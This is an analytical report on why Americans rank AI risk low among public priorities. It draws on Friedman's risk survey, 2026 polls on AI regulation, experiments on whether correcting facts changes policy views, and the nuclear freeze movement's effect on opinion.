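Views of victims and of government's duty account for much of the ranking, at least among the 100 risks in Friedman's survey. By his figures, AI would rise far more if people thought it as unfair as nuclear war, and as much government's job to prevent, than if they thought it killed as many people as cancer. This is a correlation, however, and no campaign has yet been shown to shift either judgement that far. In 2026 most Americans already say that government should keep AI under control, yet few rank it first.

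### Terrorism, motorcycles and climate change

Between 2004 and 2013, about 64 motorcyclists died each year for every 100,000 registered motorcycles, while terrorists killed about 0.004 per 100,000 Americans. Friedman's respondents correctly ranked motorcycle accidents as deadlier, placing them 28th for mortality and terrorism 51st. Yet they ranked terrorism third for spending and motorcycle accidents 79th. They also ranked terrorism second for unfairness to its victims, after child abuse, and second for government's responsibility to reduce it, after nuclear war. Motorcycle accidents ranked 84th for unfairness and 72nd for government responsibility.

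In the formula with three predictors (harm, unfairness and responsibility), perceived harm alone would put motorcycle accidents ahead of terrorism by 0.03. Unfairness puts terrorism ahead by 0.23, and responsibility adds another 0.18. Together, the three predictors account for 0.38 of the actual 0.45 difference in priority.

Voters often think government has more responsibility to prevent harms they consider unfair, but the two judgments can differ. Friedman gives the example of soldiers, who volunteer for a dangerous job, though most voters presumably think government has a special duty to protect them. A voter could consider the shooting of children more unfair and still put soldiers first. Opioid overdoses ranked 68th for unfairness but 18th for government responsibility and 27th for spending. Sympathy can also depend on who the victims are. Friedman notes that people who died in the crack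 cocaine epidemic of the 1980s received much less sympathy than opioid users do today.

The next table compares actual priority scores with the ones that the three-predictor formula gives.

| Risk | Harm | Unfairness | Responsibility | Predicted priority | Actual priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Biological terrorism | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
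| Cyberattacks | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Pandemics | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Smoking | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Climate change | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Motorcycle accidents | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Second-hand smoke | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| AI | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The formula predicts the spending priority of second-hand smoke poorly. People thought second-hand smoke far more unfair than smoking and held government equally responsible for both, but they gave it a lower spending priority. They also thought smoking more harmful, but the formula already accounts for that. Perhaps they felt that banning smoking in restaurants would deal with second-hand smoke and cost the government almost nothing. If so, people can think a danger very unfair and still give it a low spending priority because a rule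 could address it.

The prediction for climate change is wrong in a different way, since people gave it more priority than the three judgements predict. Democrats ranked it sixth for spending and Republicans ranked it 69th, but on government's responsibility they ranked it 13th and 33rd. That 20-place gap seems too small to explain the 63-place gap on spending. Some of the remaining difference may come from beliefs about how much worse the problem will get, which are closer to the factual beliefs that campaigners try to change.

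### The reasons people give

In Friedman's follow-up survey, each person made eight comparisons, either of unfairness or of responsibility, and explained every choice with one or more reasons from a list of ten. The table shows the share of comparisons in which people picked each of the seven main reasons.

| Reason | Unfairness | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Victims cannot control their exposure | 34% | 22% |
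| The risk affects a large number of people | 30% | 35% |
| It causes extreme pain and suffering | 29% | 22% |
| The damage cannot be undone | 23% | 20% |
| Someone deliberately inflicts it | 19% | 13% |
| Citizens need government help to reduce it | 12% | 22% |
| Government can reduce it without infringing civil liberties | 11% | 17% |

People cited the number affected, the need for government help and the absence of a threat to civil liberties more often when explaining why a risk was the government's responsibility than when explaining why it was unfair. Friedman cautions that the task was complicated, so the figures are better for comparing the two columns than for judging how much each reason counts. Democrats and Republicans gave the reasons at similar rates, which suggests that they disagree more about particular risks than about what makes a risk unfair.

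The second row complicates the claim that harm hardly matters. People cited the number affected more than any other reason for holding government responsible, yet across the 100 risks, responsibility correlated only weakly with perceived harm (0.23) and much more strongly with disaster potential (0.70). When respondents said that a risk affects many people, they may have been thinking of how many it could affect in a bad year rather than how many it harmed last year. A campaign that convinced people of AI's potential for disaster might then raise AI's priority indirectly, by making the risk seem more like government's job. Friedman's main formula would not capture this indirect effect, because it compares risks that match on responsibility.

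News coverage may work in the same way. Risks that newspapers mentioned more often tended to score higher for unfairness (a correlation of 0.43), responsibility (0.47) and priority (0.55). Friedman found no sign that heavy coverage made people much worse at ranking death tolls, but he thinks it probably influences their value judgements. Editors also cover what readers already care about, so the correlations can't show how much newspapers influence readers.

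### Why AI scored so low for unfairness

AI ranked 93rd for unfairness, although by these criteria extinction caused by AI ought to seem extremely unfair. Nobody could opt out of it, it would affect everyone, and the damage would be permanent. Private citizens could do little to protect themselves, and safety rules for a few companies would restrict most people's liberties less than gun control would.

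One explanation is that respondents never pictured a victim. Most of the 100 labels named a disease, an accident or an attack, but "artificial intelligence" named only a technology. So did "nanotechnology", which ranked 99th for unfairness, and "high-energy physics experiments", which ranked 95th. Nuclear technology appeared on the list as "nuclear war" and "nuclear meltdowns", which ranked 11th and 29th. A label such as "loss of control over AI" might have scored higher even in 2017. But the label can't be the whole explanation, because "pesticides" also names a product and ranked 28th. Most people have heard of pesticides poisoning someone, but in 2017 few had heard of AI harming anyone.

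A risk from new technology could rank high without any recorded deaths. Friedman found none from cyberattacks, yet they ranked fourth for government responsibility and 17th for spending. Cyberattacks had an obvious culprit, and many people knew of companies or agencies that hackers had attacked.

Comparing biological terrorism with pandemics suggests how much a culprit matters. Both involve disease, and respondents thought they had done almost the same harm in the previous year. But biological terrorism scored 0.07 higher for unfairness and 0.14 higher for responsibility, and ranked 14th for spending while pandemics ranked 37th. It also scored higher for worry and long-term growth, so intent may not explain the whole difference.

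For AI, it therefore matters whether people imagine a criminal using it or a system acting on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, a danger with a human culprit, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Campaigners who warn about misaligned superintelligence describe something closer to an accident, in which a system that nobody intended to be harmful kills everyone. They can still blame the companies for knowingly taking the risk, as MIRI does in its film about terms and conditions. On Friedman's evidence, blaming the companies might make the danger seem more unfair than another estimate of the death toll would.

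### What the formula implies for AI

Friedman's coefficients can show roughly how far each judgement might move AI up the list. They are unstandardised, so they apply directly to the scores from 0 to 1. His main formula predicts a priority of 0.28 for AI, close to the actual 0.26.

Suppose that people thought AI as harmful as cancer, which had a harm score of 0.86:

0.11 × (0.86 − 0.17) = 0.08

Now suppose instead that they gave AI the same scores as nuclear war for unfairness (0.70) and responsibility (0.86):

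0.41 × (0.70 − 0.26) + 0.34 × (0.86 − 0.39) = 0.34

| Change to AI's scores | Added priority | New priority | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.26 | 88 |
| Harm equal to cancer's | 0.08 | 0.34 | 81 |
| Unfairness equal to nuclear war's | 0.18 | 0.44 | 64 |
| Responsibility equal to nuclear war's | 0.16 | 0.42 | 67 |
| Unfairness and responsibility both equal to nuclear war's | 0.34 | 0.60 | 31 to 37 |

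The change in harm has the smallest effect of any in the table, despite being the largest change. It would require Americans to believe that AI had done as much damage in one year as a disease that kills about 600,000 of them. Even then, AI would pass only a few risks, such as earthquakes and drownings. If AI had nuclear war's scores for unfairness and responsibility, it would rank about level with strokes and drug overdoses, and slightly ahead of pandemics.

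The result depends partly on the choice of formula. Harm has a larger coefficient in the formula with only three predictors, and AI would rank about 61st there if it matched cancer on harm. It would rank about 22nd if it matched nuclear war on the two value judgements. The gap between the two scenarios is still large, but 61st is a much better result for a campaigner than 81st.

Random error is less of a problem. Even with the coefficient for harm at the top of its 95% interval and those for unfairness and responsibility at the bottom of theirs, harm would add less to AI's priority (0.15) than unfairness and responsibility together (0.17).

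Campaigners mostly want to change beliefs about the future, and the main formula can also be applied to these. If AI had the same scores as nuclear war for disaster potential, long-term growth and worry, the formula would add about 0.08. Treating the unreliable negative coefficient for disaster potential as zero raises this increase to 0.13, which would put AI in the 70s. Even 0.13 may be too low, because disaster potential had more weight than harm in Friedman's analysis of individual comparisons.

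These numbers are not forecasts, because they rest on a correlation across 100 risks in 2017. The calculation also does not account for the likelihood that people who came to see AI as unfair would worry about it more.

### Whom Americans hold responsible in 2026

Nobody has repeated Friedman's pairwise comparisons since 2017, when AI ranked 69th for government responsibility. Recent polls used different questions, but they suggest that most Americans now see AI as a government responsibility.

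AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held these views. Only about half gave the same rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

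Many voters also think government is failing at the job. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 57% said the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. A third of Republicans criticised their own party's administration, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the poll.

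Distrust of the companies may be part of the reason. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Independent standards need not come from government, but in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones.

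The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between having no regulation, with users held responsible for any illegal activity, and requiring companies to build in safeguards, including some against bioweapons and loss of human control. Voters chose the safeguards by 78% to 8%. The mention of bioweapons probably inflated that margin, and support for federal oversight fell as low as 59% across the survey's eight wordings. But support for leaving the matter to companies or users was well short of a majority in every wording.

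Specialists divide responsibility in much the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025, about 24 risks ranging from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts rated how vulnerable seven groups were to the risks and how responsible each was for dealing with them, on scales from 1 to 5.

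| Group | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Members of the public and others affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |

The experts also gave governments, regulators and standards bodies 4 or 5 for responsibility across most risks. They rated AI users about as vulnerable as the affected public and gave them at most moderate responsibility. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". That resembles two of the reasons in Friedman's follow-up, that victims can't control their exposure and that they need government's help.

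The experts' answers are not quite comparable with the public's. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so a company could score highly because it causes the danger or because it has the engineers to fix it. Friedman asked only about the federal government, so his respondents could not say that a company should deal with a risk. That is a serious gap for AI.

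Government could also cause harm with AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters opposed the US government using AI to choose targets for military strikes, up from 49% in August 2025, according to 商傳媒. A voter who fears that government will misuse AI might want the technology controlled without wanting to give officials more money or power.

### Children, workers or everyone

Campaigners present children, workers or all of humanity as AI's victims. Friedman's results suggest that the choice could matter, but they don't show which is best.

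A risk doesn't seem especially unfair just because it kills children. Child abuse did rank first for unfairness, with a score of 0.88, and fourth for spending, while birth defects ranked fifth for unfairness and infant mortality 16th. But "firearms injuries" ranked only 45th for unfairness and 56th for spending, though Friedman notes that shootings are the third most common cause of death among American children. The label may have made respondents think of adults. Similarly, parents may be outraged by a chatbot that harmed a child and feel no differently about "AI". Tests of messages about children can address this more directly than a ranking.

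Voters most readily recognise workers as the victims of AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. Fewer, 62%, feared that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. People seem to worry about themselves as well as about workers in general. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June survey of 4,531 adults in which about half feared for a job in their own household, including 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans.

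It is harder to tell how much concern for workers would raise AI's priority. Friedman limited his list to dangers that can kill people, so his formula may not apply to unemployment. Pollsters also didn't ask whether losing a job to AI is unfair. Someone could think it is, or see it as what normally happens to workers when their trade becomes obsolete.

A danger to everyone has some disadvantages in the ranking. There is no particular person to feel sorry for. There is also one less possible reason to call the danger unfair, because no group bears more of the risk than others. Respondents in the follow-up cited that kind of unfairness in 12% of comparisons. Finally, some of the people at risk built the technology or use it every day, and others may blame them as they blame motorcyclists.

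But a threat to everyone can still seem very unfair. Nuclear war ranked 11th and pandemics 15th, even though both could reach almost anyone. Contaminated drinking water ranked fourth. Asteroid collision, which could also kill everyone, ranked 94th, one place below AI. The number of potential victims can't explain these differences. Nuclear war, unlike an asteroid collision, has a human culprit, and pandemics and contaminated water have had victims whom people remember. In 2017, AI had neither a familiar culprit nor familiar victims. By 2026 it had both, at least for scams, lost jobs and harm to children, but no one had been the victim of an AI takeover.

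The findings on second-hand smoke give some support to stressing that nobody agreed to the risk. Respondents thought second-hand smoke much more unfair than smoking, presumably because non-smokers hadn't chosen the danger, and extinction from AI would likewise kill people who had never used it. But second-hand smoke ranked only 66th for spending.

### Wanting rules and putting AI first

In the June survey, 84% of likely voters agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. The same month, Echelon Insights found that 4% of likely voters put AI among the country's two biggest issues. Even if all of that 4% wanted Congress to act, about 80% of voters wanted action on AI but considered two other issues bigger. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different samples and the first asked about two claims at once, but correcting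 for these problems could not plausibly close a gap that large.

The trade-offs in the questions help explain the gap. Quinnipiac's respondents accepted slower AI development in return for safety standards. That is little sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast, as 64% of adults did in AP-NORC's survey. None of these polls tested whether people would accept less money for hospitals or less attention to the cost of living.

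According to 商傳媒, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, told Reuters that AI is an important consideration but isn't most Americans' top issue and shouldn't be. Legislators can pass AI safety standards even if voters don't rank AI first, as long as they expect to gain support by acting or lose it by doing nothing. But voters who choose candidates on other issues rarely punish them over AI. By early October 2026, Congress had passed no law regulating AI, although majorities in both parties favored stricter rules.

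## Do priorities change when people are told how large a risk is?

Telling people the true size of a problem usually corrects their beliefs, but it often leaves their policy views unchanged. On immigration and crime, people accepted the correct figures but mostly still wanted the same policies. Terrorism is the main exception. Americans who read how few people terrorists kill gave terrorism a lower priority, and still did two weeks later.

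### How the experiments work

Friedman's survey could not show whether beliefs about harm cause people's priorities. To test that, researchers randomly assign some people to read correct figures and others to read nothing or something irrelevant. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike in politics, education and temperament, so a later difference in priorities too large to be random error must come from the figures.

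The researchers then measure both what people believe about the risk and what they want government to do. Without the question about beliefs, unchanged priorities could mean that people hadn't taken in the number they were told.

### The terrorism experiment

Silverman, Kent and Gelpi (2022) ran this test on a representative sample in *Putting Terror in Its Place*. The study had 1,250 American participants and took place in May 2019, according to Peace Science Digest's *Facts Change Americans' Beliefs About the Actual Risks of Terrorism*. Everyone read an alarming news item that cited a poll in which 63% of Americans expected major attacks soon on American soil, and quoted an official who warned that terrorists could strike at any time. The item's text is given in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025), a statistics paper that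 reuses the data.

A control group read only that. The other four groups also read that terrorism kills about 90 Americans a year on US soil, and saw the risk beside more familiar ones:

| Cause of death | An American's risk in one year |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 in 540 |
| Car accident | 1 in 8,000 |
| Home appliances | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Terrorism | 1 in 3.5 million |

One of these groups saw the figures alone. The others saw them with an endorsement from a Democratic member of Congress, a Republican member of Congress or a senior military officer. Participants then judged the importance of various national security concerns and foreign policy goals.

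The figures alone lowered the perceived importance of terrorism by 10 percentage points. According to Silverman and colleagues, fear of terrorism and demand for action against it fell to about their levels before the September 2001 attacks. Two weeks later, the ratings had changed little. Republicans gave terrorism a higher priority than Democrats, but members of both parties responded to the figures.

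The drop was only half as large with an endorsement. Each group had about 250 people, so chance may explain much of that difference, and it is weak evidence that endorsements backfire. But the drop evidently didn't require an endorsement.

### Does the result contradict Friedman?

Friedman doubts that voters would care much less about terrorism if they knew how small its toll is, but in this experiment they did care less. By his three-predictor formula, a fall of 0.10 in priority would require perceived harm to fall by about 0.34. That would take terrorism's harm score from 0.48 to 0.14, near the bottom of his list. By his main formula, even a harm score of zero would lower priority by only 0.05. The comparison is rough because the experiment used a different scale, but it suggests that learning the size of a risk can change priorities more than Friedman's correlations imply.

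However, a 10-point drop leaves most of terrorism's priority in place. If its score in Friedman's survey fell from 0.80 to 0.70, it would still be ahead of biological terrorism, which ranked 14th of 100. That is compatible with his view that people's priorities depend mainly on their judgements about victims and about government's duty. Participants also weighed terrorism only against other security and foreign policy issues, and were not asked about moving money from counterterrorism to hospitals.

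The text also combined the number with an argument, using a comparison with home appliances to question whether terrorism "really" posed a critical threat. Some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected, although that is less likely to explain their ratings two weeks later.

Other research on terrorism has found a similar pattern. Krause, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) surveyed people before and after they studied terrorism in semester-long university courses, online courses or 10-minute video lectures. Across 31 classes at 12 universities, the more people learned, the smaller they thought the threat was to themselves and to the country. The effect was largest in the most controlled settings, which included a true experiment. However, this finding concerns perceived threat rather than policy priority.

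Outside the laboratory, the correct figures have had little visible effect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that polls asking specifically about terrorism generally showed little decline in concern since 2001. The death toll was public, but most people don't see it listed beside deaths from cancer and car crashes.

### Immigration

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports the longest run of contrary results, from seven experiments over 11 years. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants there are. In an earlier study that Sides describes in Good Authority, a political science publication, their average guess was 28% of the population when the true figure was 12%. Some participants in the experiments read the correct figure as a news item from the Census Bureau.

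In one of the experiments, estimates fell by six points among people who read the figure and by 11 points among those whose initial guesses the researchers corrected. But their views on whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants did not consistently change.

The first few experiments in Hopkins, Sides and Citrin's 2016 working paper show how easily one result can mislead. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who received the correction were more opposed to immigration than those who only guessed, averaging 3.74 compared with 3.51. In 2008, people who read the figure were less opposed, averaging 3.53 compared with 3.83. Two more experiments in 2010 gave a combined difference of 0.10, which could well be chance. People whose guesses were furthest off responded no differently from the rest. The terrorism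 result comes from a single experiment, and it would be more convincing if someone had repeated it several times.

Hopkins and colleagues suspect that people dislike immigration for reasons other than the number of immigrants, and then give a high estimate of that number because it fits their view. If so, correcting the estimate would not change those reasons. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, since a person can think there are few immigrants and still object to them.

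Welfare use is closer to what opponents of immigration say they object to. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, gave Americans correct information about how much welfare Mexican immigrants use, and again found only a muted effect. The paper's title names two possible explanations. One is motivated reasoning, which means discounting evidence that threatens an opinion one already holds. The other is shifting goalposts, where someone who learns that she was wrong about welfare may decide that her real objection was always about jobs.

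### Crime

Homicide resembles the dangers on Friedman's list more closely than immigration does, and most people are wrong about whether it has been rising or falling. *The Stability of Criminal Justice Policy Views* (Esberg, Mummolo and Westwood, 2020) reports six experiments with more than 11,000 people. In the first three, some participants read that the US homicide rate had fallen from 5.5 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 4.9 in 2015, according to the FBI. The others read about a European soccer match.

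| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,571 | 1,942 | 4,242 |
| Knew of the fall after reading about soccer | 44% | 18% | 23% |
| Gain from reading the FBI figures | 46 points | 55 points | 42 points |

People learned the fact even when politicians from their own party offered competing information. But their views on the death penalty, mandatory minimum sentences and trying juveniles as adults barely changed, and they did not reliably feel safer or consider violent crime less serious. The third experiment was large enough that a five-point shift in support for a policy would probably have shown up, and a shift of that size would have required only about one in eight of the newly informed to change their minds.

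One possible reason is that people can take falling crime to mean either that harsh sentences are no longer necessary or that they work. If some readers drew each conclusion, average opinion would not change. In a fourth experiment, Esberg and colleagues tried to steer readers toward the first conclusion by showing them an argument from a senator of their own party (Elizabeth Warren or Mitch McConnell) that falling crime had reduced the need for tough laws. This had no reliable effect either.

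Two more intensive methods had small effects. About 6% of people changed their view of mandatory minimums, relative to the control group, after reading the facts together with an invented report that most people of their own race, sex and party disagreed with them. About 14% did so after having to write an argument for the side they opposed. The change rarely spread to related policies, and no campaign could get millions of voters to do a writing exercise.

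In *Perceptions of Crime and Punitive Attitudes*, Landry (2018) showed some participants a graph of the long decline in violent crime and others a graph of only the rise between 2014 and 2016. People who wrongly believed that crime was rising held far more punitive attitudes than others, and this link largely remained after Landry adjusted for party and other characteristics. Yet both graphs changed people's beliefs about crime without changing their attitudes, so the strong correlation between the two was a poor guide to the effect of changing beliefs. The link between harm and priority in Friedman's data could be misleading in the same way.

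It may be easy to correct these beliefs because people never held them firmly. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2022) found that even people who claimed to be 100% certain of a falsehood, for example about the COVID-19 death toll, often answered differently when asked again later. If someone made up a guess for an interviewer, her political opinions probably didn't depend on it, so correcting it would not change them.

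### Facts that did change policy views

Some experiments have found that information does change priorities. Martin Gilens reported in 2001 that information about the crime rate significantly affected support for prison spending, but Esberg and colleagues found no reliable effect on support for prison spending in their fourth experiment.

A study in Panama is more useful here because participants had to choose between priorities. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Can There Ever Be Good News on Crime?* reports face-to-face interviews with 1,521 people. Panama's homicide rate rose from about 10 per 100,000 in 2000 to 23 in 2009, then fell back to around 10 by 2017. The researchers could therefore truthfully show one group only the rise and another only the fall. Participants then divided a fixed budget among ways of fighting crime, so more money for prisons meant less for social programmes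 or detection.

According to the bank's *Does the Framing of Information on Crime Rates Affect Citizens' Preferences* (2021), both groups leaned more towards punishment than people who saw no graph, though the difference could be chance for the group that saw the fall. If people set priorities by the size of a problem, seeing the fall should have made them favour punishment less, and it clearly did not. Perhaps any mention of homicide makes people want to punish someone.

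The terrorism experiment avoided this complication because both groups read about terrorism and only the figures differed. In Panama the control group saw nothing, so the result mixes the effect of the numbers with the effect of being reminded about crime.

Information about a policy seems to change people's views more than information about the problem it addresses. Esberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their views on school spending after learning how much schools already received, and on the estate tax after learning who benefits from it. Facts about wrongful convictions reduced support for the death penalty but did not increase support for broader police reform. Good Authority mentions a study in which a package of facts about immigrants' numbers, work and language increased support for immigration. These results fit Friedman's caveat that better information about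 policies could still change what Americans want.

### Why terrorism was different

The terrorism text compared terrorism with other dangers, whereas the immigration and crime texts mostly gave a single share or trend. A comparison comes close to telling people what the ranking should be, which could plausibly explain why the results differed. Nobody tested this, because every group that received the terrorism figures also received the comparison.

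Trusted messengers can't be the explanation. Endorsements did not strengthen the terrorism figures, and senators did not help with crime.

Prior opinion probably accounts for some of the difference. Views of terrorism differed only mildly between the parties in 2019, and Silverman and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to more polarised subjects. Immigration is one such subject. In Panama, people who had known nothing about crime rates changed their views most. Crime in the United States fits this explanation less well. Majorities in both parties support some of the same tough measures and some of the same reforms, yet learning the facts did not change people's opinions on them.

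The studies also measured different outcomes. The number of terrorism deaths bears directly on how important terrorism is, but a reader needs some theory about what prison does to get from a homicide rate to an opinion on mandatory minimums. Facts may therefore change worry, perceived threat and importance more readily than support for a law. But this can't fully explain the difference either, because the homicide figures did not change even how serious people considered violent crime.

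### What AI shares with these cases

| | Terrorism | Immigration | US crime | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Party divide | Mild | Large | Large on trends, smaller on sentencing | Mild |
| Effect of the correct figure | Makes the problem look smaller | Makes it look smaller | Usually makes it look smaller | Campaigners want it to look larger |
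| What people judged | Importance | Immigration levels | Laws and sentencing | Both priority and laws matter |

AI resembles terrorism most in that the political parties are not far apart on it. Many people also have no settled view of AI, like the Panamanians whom the graphs influenced most. A campaigner could reasonably hope that evidence can still change such opinions.

Participants accepted the homicide rate because the FBI had counted the dead, but nobody can count the future victims of AI, and specialists disagree about whether there will be any. A campaigner could imitate the terrorism table using the 5% chance of extinction this century that the median American gave in Coleman and colleagues' study. That is roughly 1 in 1,500 a year, which would place extinction between cancer and car accidents. But the 5% figure is a guess, so a reader could reject it without disputing any facts.

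The number of deaths AI has caused so far would work against an awareness campaign. A company that opposed regulation could publish the number of people AI killed last year beside the number killed by home appliances. If people respond to such figures for AI as they do for terrorism, some readers would give AI a lower priority.

Most of these experiments also told people that a problem was smaller than they thought. There is less evidence on what happens when people learn that a problem is larger. De Bartolomeis and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans learned how much more often employers call back applicants with white-sounding names. Beliefs about the extent of discrimination converged, but support for policies to help Black Americans did not.

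People may also become insensitive to rising death tolls at quite small numbers. *The Risks We Dread* reports four experiments in which people read that a disease, a leak of poisonous fumes or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town. Fear was higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but not detectably higher for 1,000 than for 100. In the first experiment, fear rose by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 between 10 and 100 deaths and did not rise between 100 and 1,000, although the margin of error allows for a rise of about one point.

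Even the successful experiment involved only one reading and a follow-up two weeks later. Silverman and colleagues don't expect a single exposure to change opinion permanently. They think lasting change would take a sustained shift in how the media and public figures talk about the danger.

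## What did earlier campaigns on nuclear war, climate and pandemics achieve?

Earlier campaigns changed how people pictured a catastrophe and, for a few weeks, how often they thought about it, but seldom changed which policies they wanted. The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s probably influenced the American government, but it worked largely by organising people who already agreed with it. Climate campaigners have faced a divide between political parties that better information hasn't closed. In Britain, even COVID-19 did more to raise support for contingency plans than to make people expect extinction by disease.

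AI campaigners often find these cases encouraging. Wilson credits mass movements with the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Polls from the years of the nuclear freeze campaign don't fit his view that public sentiment changes first and governments follow.

### The freeze movement and its ready-made majority

Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She and a fellow activist drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984, which Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. They planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then "Middle America" through a public education campaign, and only then enter electoral politics. Volunteers handed out literature and brought freeze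 resolutions to town meetings, city councils and state legislatures.

The nuclear freeze movement grew faster than its founders had planned. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the localities. More than 11 million people voted for it, according to *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024), a study by a peace scholar and veteran activist.

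Yet support for a freeze hardly changed during this time. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 averaged 72% in favour and 20% against, virtually the same as six polls in 1982. Those polls can't rule out an earlier rise, since the campaign began in 1980. But *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, put support for a mutual freeze at 77% and cited evidence that it had been stable since 1945.

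By 1979, peace groups were asking the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons, which most Americans opposed. Forsberg told them that year that the great majority of Americans would completely agree if they asked both superpowers to stop. She had found a demand that suited existing opinion, and the campaign then made that opinion visible.

The campaign's effect on priorities is harder to judge. In surveys reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy*, the share of Americans naming nuclear war as the country's chief concern rose from 17% in 1982 to 26% by early 1985. Over the same period, the share naming unemployment fell from 46% to 24%, which left more people free to name something else. Assuming one answer per person, nuclear war's share of the answers other than unemployment rose only from 31% to 34%, so about seven of the nine points would have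 come from the recovery in jobs.

A year later, in January 1986, Gallup recorded a lower figure, with 11% of Americans naming nuclear war and the arms race as the most pressing problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). The two polls probably used different questions, so the gap doesn't show that concern had collapsed.

People did not come to think nuclear war more likely, either. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a master's thesis (Powell, 2023), compiled 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991. The average share of respondents who expected a nuclear war was 40% in 1982, 39% in 1983, when the warnings were most vivid, and 22.5% in 1991, when the Cold War was nearly over. The questions covered different periods and used different wording, so small changes mean little, but the long decline suggests that people responded more to relations between the superpowers than to campaigners.

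### *The Day After* and its hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Around 100 million people watched, more than half of American adults. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how nuclear freeze groups obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and wrote a manual for volunteers who might be interviewed. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes in the day before and after the broadcast. Conservatives also expected the film to change public opinion, and complained that it would frighten people into supporting disarmament.

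Researchers had weeks of notice before the broadcast, so they could survey people in advance, which is rare for a media event. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people at home two weeks beforehand and again afterwards. Fiske's review covers many more such studies, and the table gives its main conclusions.

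| What researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| How often people thought about nuclear war | More often, but the effect faded after several weeks |
| How they pictured the aftermath | Bleaker about food, medical care, social order and their own survival |
| Worry and other feelings | Somewhat stronger in some studies, for at least two weeks |
| Seeking information | More calls to antinuclear groups |
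| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change, from minutes to months afterwards |

A 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, found much the same pattern. Viewers became more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their views on nuclear policy.

People who hadn't watched *The Day After* also thought more about nuclear war and felt more hopeless about it, so the weeks of publicity and argument around the film may have mattered more than the film itself. Non-viewers had heard so much about it that they weren't a true control group, which makes the studies harder to interpret. If the publicity had changed everyone's policy views equally, comparing viewers with non-viewers would not have shown the change. Surveys taken before and after the film would have, but they found no such change.

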